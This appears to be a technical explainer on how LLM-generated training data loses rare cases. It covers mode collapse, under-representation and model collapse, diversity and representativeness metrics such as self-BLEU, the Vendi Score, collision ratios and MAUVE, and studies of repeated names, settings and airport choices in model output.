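# Mode Collapse and Under-Representation in LLM-Generated Training Data

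## What synthetic training data is and how it can lose rare cases

Synthetic training data is text that one language model writes and developers use to train another. The first model is called the generator and the second the student. *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers turn to generated text because human text can be expensive, scarce or private.

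Text generated by an LLM tends to repeat common patterns and leave out rare names, unusual styles and small groups of people. A student model trained only on such text gets no examples of these cases, and nothing in the dataset itself shows that they are missing.

### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it picks a special token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens picked gives the probability of the complete text.

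Suppose that after "She plays the" a model gives "piano" a probability of 0.2 and "oud" 0.0001, and that "every evening" then finishes the sentence with probability 0.01 in both cases. The piano sentence has a probability of 0.002 and the oud sentence 0.000001. The model can produce either, but a program sampling from it will write the piano sentence about 2,000 times for each time it writes the oud sentence.

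*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) represents the texts a model can generate as a tree. The root is the start of the text, each branch is a possible next token, and each path that reaches an end marker is a complete text. The model spreads a total probability of 1 over all those paths. The most likely path, or a handful of samples, gives an incomplete picture of that distribution. A synthetic dataset consists of thousands or billions of draws from the tree, and whether rare cases appear in it depends on the probabilities of the unlikely branches.

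A model learns these probabilities in training. In pre-training, developers adjust it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, whose probabilities roughly follow the frequencies in that text. Post-training then deliberately changes the probabilities to turn the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning (training toward the answers that human or machine raters prefer) and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and an automatic check or a rater scores the result. A generator is usually a post-trained model because it has to follow instructions, so its output reflects post-training as well as the web text used in pre-training.

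### From a prompt to a dataset

Take a bank that wants a small program to sort customer complaints by subject. A developer writes a prompt such as "Write a complaint to a bank about a blocked card", runs it many times, does the same for the other subjects, throws out the unusable results, and trains a small model on the rest. Long and colleagues write the generating step as

D_gen ← M_p(T, D_sup)

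where M is the generator, p the prompt, T the task and D_sup any supporting material, such as a few real complaints. The arrow stands for sampling, and D_gen is the dataset that comes out. A good prompt, in their account, usually has a description of the task, some conditions that the text should meet (a topic, a length, a style) and a few worked examples.

Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, found that most published methods collect many samples and then remove the low-quality ones, often discarding most of the output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, lists the usual filtering steps: removing near-duplicates, removing text to which a reference model assigns low probability, checking the format, and having another model score what remains.

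Industrial tools follow the same plan with more stages. In NVIDIA's open-source *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), a developer defines each field of a record separately. Some fields, such as a persona's age, hold values drawn from a specified statistical distribution. A language model writes other fields from those values, and validators and model judges then pass or reject the finished record. For a dataset of database queries, the tool might sample a database layout, write a question about it, write the query, check the query's syntax and score the result.

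### What developers use it for, and how much of it there is

Training a classifier like the bank's complaint sorter is the oldest and smallest use of synthetic data. In early work of this kind, researchers put the label in the prompt so that each class got its share of examples.

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to carry out requests, needs a broader range of text. The Self-Instruct method starts with a small set of instructions written by people and repeatedly has a model generate new tasks, inputs and answers from them. Developers also generate whole sequences of actions for agents, including tool calls and simulated results.

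Pre-training uses by far the most synthetic data, and the generator commonly rewrites web pages instead of writing from scratch. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used generators to turn web pages into tables, math problems, question lists and tutorials, producing about 10.5 billion tokens for each experiment. They mixed each set in equal parts with ordinary web text and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student model from scratch. The student trained with the math problems averaged 15.31 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 13.77 for a student trained on the best web collection they tested. Developers accept the risk of losing rare cases because of gains like this.

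Some developers now train models on trillions of synthetic tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, gives a total of about 10 trillion for pre-training. Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, so close to half of that corpus is synthetic. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion of those were rewritten web text, about 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and some 800 billion were code. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an open pre-training corpus that is entirely synthetic. Comparable figures for other models are hard to find because even developers who release a model seldom disclose how they built its data.

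### The long tail and three different faults

The target distribution is the standard for judging what a dataset is missing. It is the real population of texts or people that the dataset should represent, with its true frequencies. For the bank, it is the complaints that customers actually send.

Many target distributions have a long tail of many items that are each rare but together make up a substantial share. If 500 medical conditions each account for 0.1% of visits to a clinic, any one of them is easy to overlook, but together they account for half of all visits. A dataset that covers only the common conditions would leave out that half.

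People who complain about the variety of generated text often treat low diversity, wrong proportions and decay over repeated training as one problem. These can occur separately, and fixing one may not help with another.

Low diversity is called mode collapse. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) define it as a model's outputs repeating or resembling one another more often than samples from the target population do. By this definition, a generator that writes about blocked cards 95% of the time has not collapsed if 95% of real complaints concern blocked cards. Skobelev and colleagues also found the opposite error, in models whose output varied more than the human data. Other writers use the term more loosely. Rios-Sialer traces it to GANs, an earlier family of generative models, and notes that for language models it now covers a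 wide range of phenomena.

A category is under-represented when its share of the synthetic data is smaller than its share of the target distribution. This can happen without any loss of variety. Suppose 60% of real complaints are about cards, 30% about fees and 10% about access for disabled customers, and the generator produces the same three subjects at 10%, 30% and 60%. Two complaints picked at random share a subject 46% of the time in either collection, so a measure of variety by subject would be the same for both, even though card complaints have fallen to a sixth of their true share. Variety can also be lost when every subject has the right share, for example if all the complaints about access are the same letter with the names changed.

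Model collapse, which is easily confused with mode collapse, is the loss of diversity or quality when successive models are trained on the output of earlier ones. Van Duijn and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that rare events come up less often in each generated dataset, so each new model loses a little more of the tail. Mode collapse needs only one model and can be present in the first batch of text it generates.

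### A group that makes up 1% of the population

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the real population but appears in only 0.1% of a generator's examples. If a developer collects 1,000 of these examples, an average of one will be about the group, compared with 10 if the generator matched the population. The group could easily be missing from the dataset altogether.

The expected number of examples about the group is 1,000 times its share. That gives 10 in a sample of real text and 1 in the generated dataset. For the group to be wholly absent, every one of the 1,000 draws has to miss it. If the draws are independent, the chance of that is (1 − share)¹⁰⁰⁰:

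| | Share | Expected count | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 1% | 10 | 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% |
| Generator | 0.1% | 1 | 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% |

The share fell by a factor of 10, and the chance of total absence rose by a factor of about 8,500.

Generating more examples makes the group less likely to be missing entirely, but it remains under-represented. With 10,000 generated examples, the chance of missing the group drops back to about 0.005%, but the student still trains on only about 10 examples of it, compared with 100 in a real sample of the same size. If those 10 are near-copies of each other, the student learns even less than it would from 10 varied examples.

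The clinic's 500 rare conditions are different because even real data would miss many of them. A sample of 1,000 real visits would miss roughly 184. If a generator cut each condition's share to a tenth of its real value, a synthetic sample of the same size would miss about 452. So a condition's absence from a small synthetic dataset does not by itself prove that the generator is at fault. The fair comparison is with a real sample of the same size.

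### Where rare cases drop out

Some rare cases are missing before the generator exists, because its own training text never contained them. Rios-Sialer distinguishes this from losses caused by the model, since archives record some populations poorly and a model that reproduced an archive perfectly would repeat its gaps. Engineers at the Russian company Yandex measured a loss of this kind in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). They searched for web pages that helped answer a set of factual questions, confirmed that training on those pages improved a model's answers, and then looked for the pages in their own training corpus. Their initial selection of sources had left out 41% of the pages, and later filters had removed another 24%, leaving only 35% for the model to learn from.

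The generator can still give too little probability to cases it has learned. Post-training shifts probability toward answers that raters like, and sampling settings can exclude unlikely tokens at every step. These effects alone may reduce a group from 1% of the training text to 0.1% of the generated text.

The prompt can narrow the output further. Long and colleagues report that a direct request for data often produces highly repetitive text, even at a sampling setting meant to increase randomness. Developers can vary the output by adding topics, personas or real documents to the prompt. Grounding means giving the generator a real document or record to rewrite instead of having it invent text from memory. But a topic list or document collection can also miss rare cases. For example, if a topic list omits the oud, the prompts built from it won't include the oud either.

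The next stage, filtering, can remove rare cases that the earlier stages preserved. Suppose a quality filter keeps 80% of ordinary examples but only 40% of those about the 1% group, because the group's names and spellings were rare in the filter's own training data. The group's share falls again, from 0.1% to about 0.05%, and the chance that 1,000 filtered examples omit it rises from 37% to about 61%. Removing text to which a reference model assigns low probability is especially risky, since text about rare things is often improbable. The K2-Horizon team decided against strict checking of its synthetic pre-training data partly because strict checking would have reduced diversity. They removed gross defects, such as truncated texts and endless loops, but kept math solutions that might be wrong. This left errors in the data, which the team judged tolerable because most of the tokens in a wrong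 solution are still sound.

The student model can lose rare cases too. If only one in a thousand training examples mentions the group, the student may learn almost nothing from it; van Duijn and colleagues note that small students often fail on long-tail knowledge. If a developer then uses that student as the next generator, the losses start again from a lower share. A second tenfold cut would reduce the group from 0.1% to 0.01% of examples, and about 90% of 1,000-example datasets would then not mention it at all.

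## How to measure what a generated dataset has lost

Some measures of diversity use only the generated dataset and show how much its texts repeat or resemble one another. Others compare the dataset with real text, which is the only way to find out what is missing. Developers often go without this comparison because a shortage of real text may be why they generated data.

### Repeated words

The simplest measure is vocabulary size, the number of different words in the dataset. A related measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) by the total number of n-grams. Both depend on the amount of text. A longer dataset has a larger vocabulary and usually a lower distinct-n, because common words repeat. Vocabulary size also ignores how often each word appears, so a word or misspelling that appears once counts as much as a word that appears a thousand times.

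Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed self-BLEU as a test for mode collapse. BLEU is a score from machine translation that rises with the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each generated text against all the others and takes the average:

Self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ BLEU(sᵢ, all texts except sᵢ)

A high self-BLEU score means the texts share many phrases. "My card was blocked on Monday" and "My card was blocked on Friday" share five of their six words and three of their four three-word sequences. "The bank froze my debit card last weekend" describes the same problem but shares only two words with either sentence. A dataset full of such paraphrases would get a good (low) self-BLEU score even though it covers only one kind of complaint.

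### Similar meanings

Embeddings can detect similar meaning in texts that are worded differently. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The mean cosine similarity over all pairs of texts is a common measure of how similar the texts in a dataset are, and *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) uses it alongside self-BLEU to compare human and model writing.

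*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) uses colored shapes to illustrate two weaknesses of averaging similarity over pairs. First, the average becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a dataset has k equally common and completely different kinds of text, the average similarity is 1/k, so going from 2 kinds to 4 lowers it by 0.25, but going from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 0.005. Second, the average ignores whether features vary together. Suppose half of a bank's complaints are about cards and half about fees, half are angry and half polite, and two complaints get 0.5 points of similarity for sharing a subject and 0.5 for sharing a tone. The average is 0.5 whether every card complaint is angry and every fee complaint polite, or all four combinations are equally common.

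The Vendi Score tells those two datasets apart, giving 2 for one and about 2.8 for the other. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n texts, and uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, which are numbers that describe how the similarities are grouped:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When the texts form groups of identical copies, with no similarity between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the dataset. Ninety copies of one text and ten of another give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38. The score runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to n, when no two are at all alike, so it can be read as the effective number of different texts. Its value depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same one.

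DCScore is a newer alternative from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*. It treats each text as a class of its own and asks how confidently a classifier could tell that text from the rest:

DCScore = Σᵢ [exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ)]

Like the Vendi Score, DCScore is meant to run from 1 to n, but its value depends heavily on the setting τ. For 1,000 texts with no similarity to one another, the formula gives 957 at τ = 0.1 and only 2.7 at τ = 1. DCScore is appealing because it can be faster than the Vendi Score. With one common similarity function, it took about a quarter as long on 64,000 texts, though the Vendi Score was faster with a simpler function.

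To validate DCScore, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues generated datasets at 21 sampling temperatures and checked whether higher temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more probable, got higher scores. DCScore's rank correlation with temperature was between 0.978 and 0.997, and the Vendi Score did about as well. But distinct-n, which only counts n-grams, had a correlation of 0.970 to 0.994, so the test is not very demanding. The test also doesn't show whether the text resembles any real population, because raising the temperature adds randomness of every kind.

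### The collision ratio

Skobelev and colleagues build the target into the measure. Their starting point is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from a distribution are the same:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

Its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of choices. Four equally likely answers have C = 0.25 and an effective number of 4. The collision ratio compares the generator with the target:

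R = C(model) / C(target)

A value above 1 means too little diversity, and a value below 1 means too much. Suppose the target has a common item, a less common item and a rare item, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The table compares this target with two generators, one that concentrates on the common item and one that swaps the shares of the common and rare items.

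| | Common | Middling | Rare | C | 1/C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2.63 | |
| Concentrated model | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.665 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Reversed model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.63 | 1.00 |

Two texts from the concentrated model match 1.75 times as often as they should. The reversed model gets a perfect score because C doesn't depend on which item has which share. The bank's complaints in reversed proportions get a perfect score for the same reason.

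This happens with real models. Skobelev and colleagues, who use R mainly to follow models through fine-tuning, asked four language models to answer opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10 on three surveys, which looks almost ideal. But the median total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, was at least 0.318 for every model on every survey. So for a typical question and group, Qwen3.5-2B showed about the right amount of disagreement but put roughly a third or more of its probability on the wrong answers.

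Two long texts almost never match exactly, so for long texts C becomes the expected similarity of two draws, on a scale from 0 to 1. One such measure is the mean pairwise similarity of embeddings, rescaled to that range if necessary. Dividing a model's value by the value for human text gives a version of R.

### Diversity and representativeness

Diversity depends only on the dataset, while representativeness depends on how well the dataset matches its target, so a dataset can gain one while losing the other. Havrilla and colleagues define a diverse dataset as one that spreads evenly over all possible examples. By that standard, a generator that produced the three items above equally often would be more diverse than the target, but it would write about the rare item 1.7 times as often as people do. That may be what a developer wants when training a classifier to recognize rare cases, but it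 would be a serious error in a simulated survey.

The Vendi Score needs no reference data, which Friedman and Dieng present as an advantage, but this also means it cannot show whether anything is missing. A bank's dataset could have a high score because it covers forty kinds of card complaint in many tones, and still have no complaints from disabled customers.

### Why a lost 1% category hardly registers

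Squaring makes small shares tiny, so a category with a share of 1% adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to C. If the target has shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, and a generator never produces the last category and gives its share to the third, C rises from 0.3762 to 0.38. R is then 1.01, which few people would investigate.

The effective number 1/C belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, where the order q sets how much weight rare items get:

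D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The same loss looks very different at different orders:

| Order | Meaning | Before the loss | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of categories present | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 | Exponential of the entropy | 2.91 | 2.80 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 1/C | 2.66 | 2.63 | 1.0% |
| ∞ | 1 / largest share | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The Vendi Score has order 1, so it is only somewhat better than C at reflecting rare categories. In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) show a collection with four classes, one of them rare, that scores about 3. They define Vendi scores of other orders and recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity.

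A diversity score of very low order can miss the loss of a rare class. Pasarkar and Dieng simulated a molecule that spends about 1% of its time in one shape, removed every sample with that shape, and compared scores before and after. Scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed noticeably, but scores of very low and very high order hardly changed. The two researchers suggest that very low orders detect a rare class only when the members of each class are much alike, because otherwise variation within the large classes also counts as diversity. Generated texts probably have the same problem, because their wording varies even when their meaning is the same.

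A long tail can also lose many categories at once with little effect on R. In the clinic with 500 rare conditions, suppose five common conditions, at 10% each, account for the other half of visits. If a generator drops 250 of the rare conditions and doubles the shares of the other 250, the dataset loses conditions that make up a quarter of real visits, but C only rises from 0.0505 to 0.051, and R is again 1.01.

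### Entities and coverage

Names are easier to count than meanings, and programs called entity recognizers can mark the people, organizations, places and products in a text. *SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) uses an entity recognizer to compute entity entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is an entity's share of all mentions of its type. The value is low when a few famous names account for most mentions. The measure doesn't compare the generated text with real text, and a generator could raise the value by inventing names.

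Entity recall is the share of entities in a sample of real text that also appear in the synthetic data. In one test, Divekar and Durrett compared 8,000 real product reviews with 8,000 that a model had written from a prompt with 32 examples. Recall was 0.05, but it rose to 0.23 when they weighted each entity by how often the real reviews mentioned it. The generator had reproduced few of the entities, and mostly the common ones. The weighted figure is a better measure of how much the dataset resembles ordinary text, while the unweighted figure is a better measure of how many rare entities are missing.

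Coverage applies the same idea to any set of categories by measuring the share of the target's categories that appear at least once. A category that has fallen from 1,000 examples to 1 therefore still counts as covered. Coverage also grows with the size of the dataset. When there are no ready-made categories, *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a test on embeddings, also called recall, that estimates the share of a set of real texts that lies close to at least one generated text.

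These measures can contradict the ones based on wording. Divekar and Durrett cut several published synthetic datasets to 6,000 examples each and scored them all the same way. Film reviews generated with a method called SunGen had more varied wording than real reviews (a self-BLEU of 15.4 against 27.9, where lower means less repetition) but much less varied names (an entity entropy of 4.9 against 7.5). A news dataset from a method called ReGen had the opposite pattern, with more varied names than real news (8.1 against 6.6) but far more repeated phrasing (56.5 against 17.1). A developer who reported only the more favorable measure could call either dataset more diverse than human text.

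### Distance from the target

KL divergence compares two whole distributions, category by category. With p for the target and q for the generator,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence between the target and the generator's distribution is zero only when the two are identical. The concentrated model in the earlier table has a divergence of 0.25 and the reversed model 0.27, so the reversed model is slightly worse by this measure, even though its collision ratio is perfect. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of two distributions differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. A generator with a small divergence must therefore have about the right diversity, but the reversed model shows that a generator can have the right diversity without being close to the target.

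The order of p and q matters. KL(p‖q) is large when the generator rarely writes something that people do write, and KL(q‖p) is large when it often writes something that people do not. If the generator gives a real category zero probability, KL(p‖q) is infinite, whether the category's true share is 30% or 0.01%. The usual fix is to replace zeros with a tiny number. Skobelev and colleagues use 0.0000001 and check their results with values ten times larger and ten times smaller. Across that range, a missing 1% category adds between 0.09 and 0.14 to the total, so two audits are comparable only if they replace zeros with the same number.

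Whole texts have no ready-made categories, and nobody knows their true probabilities. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, get around both problems by making categories from embeddings. They collect human and machine texts (5,000 generations in each of their tests), turn all of them into vectors, sort the vectors into k clusters, and count how many texts of each kind fall into each cluster. That gives two distributions, p and q, over the same k clusters. They then compare each one with a mixture of the two, m = λp + (1 − λ)q, which avoids infinite values because m is never zero where either p or q is positive. Varying λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve through the points

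(exp(−c·KL(q‖m)), exp(−c·KL(p‖m)))

where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is at most 1, which it reaches only when the distributions are the same.

MAUVE penalizes both unrealistic and missing text, but a single score does not distinguish between them. Mixing also reduces the penalty for a lost category. If a generator drops a 1% category and is otherwise correct, KL(p‖m) for an equal mixture is about 0.002, compared with 0.049 for the concentrated model. A rare category may also never get its own cluster. If complaints about access share a cluster with complaints about branches, the access complaints can disappear without changing the cluster counts.

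More clusters would separate finer categories, but they need more text. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) bounds the sampling error of a closely related score, and the bound grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of clusters and n is the number of texts. The proof has to allow for missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from a finite sample, such as the rare conditions that don't appear in 1,000 real clinic visits.

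### Judges that read one example at a time

Many developers check a synthetic dataset by having a person or a model rate each example and averaging the ratings. A dataset made up of a thousand copies of one excellent complaint would get a high average. Havrilla and colleagues point out that rating examples individually works for quality, which each example has by itself, but that diversity is difficult to define for a single example.

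Missing examples get no rating, so they don't count against the average, which may even rise without them. Suppose a judge gives ordinary complaints 8 out of 10, but gives complaints from a 1% group 7 because their phrasing is unfamiliar. If the group disappears, the average rises from 7.99 to 8. Zhu, Lu and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried scoring generated sentences with a grammar check. Models with worse mode collapse tended to score higher, possibly because they had learned only a few grammatical patterns and used them correctly.

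### What a sound audit needs

An audit needs a real sample from the target distribution. For example, if a bank's sample includes only complaints from its website, it will miss complaints made by phone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues warn that reference data takes time to collect and can introduce its own biases.

The prompts should match as well. If ten prompts each produce the same text a hundred times, the combined dataset appears to contain ten kinds of text, and only a comparison within each prompt reveals the repetition. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* therefore compared texts within each teaching unit. For every unit, it drew 20 random sets of model outputs, each as large as the set of human texts, and averaged the results.

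Equal sample sizes matter because most of these measures change with the number of texts. Self-BLEU tends to rise as texts are added, because each text has more others to match, and the maximum Vendi Score equals the sample size. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) accounted for this when testing whether long conversations between models become less varied. It cut the text into blocks of 16 tokens, drew 200 equal-sized samples from an early and a late phase of each conversation, and divided each Vendi Score by the number of blocks. The average fell from 0.716 to 0.696, a difference small enough that unequal sample sizes could have hidden or created it.

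Collision probability has a bias of its own in small samples. Squaring the observed shares amounts to pairing every answer with itself as well as with the others, and an answer always matches itself. With ten answers from the target in the earlier table, the estimate of C averages 0.442 when the true value is 0.38. A model that matched the target perfectly would then have a ratio of about 0.86 and would look too varied. Skobelev and colleagues avoid this by counting only pairs of different respondents:

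Ĉ = Σ mₐ(mₐ − 1) / [m(m − 1)]

where mₐ of the m respondents gave answer a.

Finally, an audit needs counts by category, since none of the summary scores reliably detects the loss of a small group. The sample has to be large enough for a category's absence to be evidence of a loss. If a category's true share is 1%, a faithful sample of 300 texts has about a 5% chance of containing none, so its absence from 300 generated texts is reasonable evidence. For a share of 0.1%, the same evidence takes about 3,000 texts. The classifier also has to be accurate on rare categories. If it wrongly assigns 1% of ordinary texts to a group that makes up 1% of the population, a dataset with no examples of that group will appear to have about the right number. Someone should therefore read the texts that it places in the smallest categories.

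## Missing entities, topics and styles

When a prompt says only "Write a story", current language models mostly write about the same few people and places. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five short prompts of this kind to four models, running each prompt 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contain the word "lighthouse". Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

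To find the most repeated details, Hamilton and Mimno had another model extract the character names, settings and professions from every story. They kept words that at least two of the four models had produced, then used a statistical cutoff to select the 11 most common: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). At least one of the 11 appears in 88.3% of the stories. Adding 50 more words to the list raises the figure to 98%.

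Human writers rarely use these words. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. Lighthouses are also rare in amateur fiction, with mentions in only 235 (0.09%) of 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum. Differences in prompting are unlikely to fully explain the nearly 600-fold gap, although Reddit's writers respond to many different prompts and the generated stories came from five near-identical requests.

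The setting is common to all four models, while each name belongs mostly to one of them. The table gives occurrences per million words:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 3 7B | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |

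A developer who used all four generators would therefore get a wider range of names than from Gemini alone, but the word "lighthouse" would still appear far too often. Even GPT-5.4-Mini, which used it least, used it about 240 times as often as the novelists did.

Hamilton and Mimno chose small models to save money, though they observed that larger models from the same families write similar stories. They also saw similar behavior with more detailed prompts, but all their figures come from simple requests in English.

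### What OLMo's training data explains

Hamilton and Mimno were able to check OLMo 3's training data because the Allen Institute for AI publishes it. In the web fiction used for pre-training, "lighthouse" occurs 4.6 times per million words, slightly less often than in the novels. An abundance of lighthouse stories in that fiction therefore doesn't seem to explain why OLMo 3 writes so many.

The post-training data comes only slightly closer. A classifier found 78,958 stories in it, and only 3,053 of them, just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. On a balanced test, about a quarter of the texts this classifier labeled as fiction were something else, so the true share could be a little higher, but it would still be far below 88%. OLMo's own stories use "Elara" about 60 times as often as the post-training stories do, and "lighthouse" about 190 times as often.

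The words are more common in the data for the later stages of post-training. They appear in 3% of the stories used for fine-tuning on examples, 8% of those used for preference tuning and 11% of those used for reinforcement learning. These shares are approximate because the counts by stage add up to slightly less than the total. The pattern suggests that the later stages amplified a small set of stories, but nobody has retrained OLMo without those stories to see whether lighthouses disappear from its output.

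The search also does not explain why training would amplify these stories in particular. Much of the other fiction in the post-training data is fan fiction about copyrighted characters or has adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid both, leaving bland stories about lighthouse keepers as the safest choice. They leave testing this to future work. The training data of the other three models is not public, so a shared source for the lighthouses is also only a guess.

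The search does show that the frequency of something in the training data is a poor guide to its frequency in the output. A developer who finds that lighthouses are rare in a generator's training text cannot conclude that they will be rare in the synthetic data.

### Common names in fiction that are rare in life

In LLM-written fiction, a few rare character names crowd out all others, including common ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each built around five pictures or words. On average, more than a fifth of a model's characters had that model's most common name, even when the prompt asked it to avoid clichéd names.

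In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names was among the five most popular real ones. In English, none was among the 100 most popular names in US records. French was the exception, with Leo at the top of both lists, but 16.6% of generated characters had the name, compared with 0.7% of real newborns.

Those two French figures put a lower limit on the collision ratio, R. Leo alone contributes 0.166², or 0.028, to the generator's collision probability. A distribution's collision probability cannot exceed its largest share, so the figure for real births is at most 0.007. R is therefore at least 4. Birth records are an imperfect target for fiction, since novelists don't pick names at random from the population, but novelists would have to repeat names far more than parents do to close the gap.

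Some models repeat names much more than others. Two characters picked at random from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stories had the same name 18.8% of the time, the rate expected if the model used about five names equally often. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 3.8%, equivalent to about 26 names. The most common names also differ by language. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the 50 most common names in each pair of languages, an average of only 9% of the names in the combined list appeared in both languages' lists. An audit of English stories would therefore miss most of the names that a model overuses in German.

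Place names repeat as well. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) divides the number of different proper nouns in a set of generated texts by the total number of proper nouns. The ratio was 12.0% for the standard instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 24.7% for a version trained to give more varied answers. There is no human figure for comparison, but the doubling shows that limited knowledge of names does not fully explain the original model's repetition.

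### Airports, restaurants and products

It is hard to say what is missing from a set of stories, because there is no fixed list of what stories can contain. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* by listing 300 commercial airports in the contiguous United States in each prompt. The prompt also described a traveler and a departure airport, and asked for the traveler's likely destinations over the next year, with a probability for each.

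Llama 3.3 70B used only 185 of the 300 airports, even across prompts with 300 different departure points, and gave the other 115 no probability. A dataset built from these answers would omit those 115 airports, even though their true share is not zero, since commercial airports have passengers. Huang and colleagues did not compare the answers with real travel, so their results cannot be used to tell whether the 185 airports kept their true shares.

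Some of this loss comes from the format, because a model that writes a short list leaves out everything below its cutoff. The first answer for a traveler from Indianapolis named 19 destinations, and repeating the prompt 20 times brought the total to only 32. The most likely destinations settled within a few repetitions while the unlikely ones kept changing, so a developer can learn a generator's common outputs from a handful of samples, but not reliably its rare ones.

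Llama 3.3 70B spread its probability over about 35 airports when asked for a full list, but its answers varied far less when it was asked for one destination at a time. In 300 separate requests at a temperature of 0.2, it chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1.0, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Midway, Chicago's other main airport, the rest of the time. Many synthetic datasets are generated one record at a time, and in a travel survey made that way, almost everyone would be flying to Chicago.

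The choice of model made a large difference. Over 20 repetitions for trips from Indianapolis, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model named 32 airports, the 405-billion-parameter model 54 and the 8-billion-parameter model 100. The 8B model's answers also changed much more between runs, so some of its variety may be noise instead of a better picture of where people fly. The smallest model spread its probability most widely in the Llama and Mistral families, but the largest did in the Qwen family. Llama's 70B and 405B models had the same most likely destination for only 30% of the traveler descriptions.

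Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 300 restaurants in Indianapolis and 300 home and kitchen products:

| | Options with more than 0.1% probability | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Airports | 29 of 300 | 75% |
| Restaurants | 103 of 300 | 49% |
| Products | 51 of 300 | 79% |

Restaurants had the longest tail, with about half of the probability outside the top ten. But much of that half went to interchangeable national chains such as Starbucks, Chipotle and Subway, so counting restaurants overstates how varied the answers are. A coverage figure for individual restaurants would need to be paired with one for kinds of restaurant.

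### Rare entities in generated datasets

Divekar and Durrett compared generated product reviews with a matching sample of real ones and found that the generated reviews contained only 5% of the entities in the real ones. The evidence from medicine is less direct. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) checks a large collection of generated clinical text for the diseases named in two standard test sets. The collection contained 194 of the 403 diseases in one set (48%) and 483 of the 1,337 in the other (36%).

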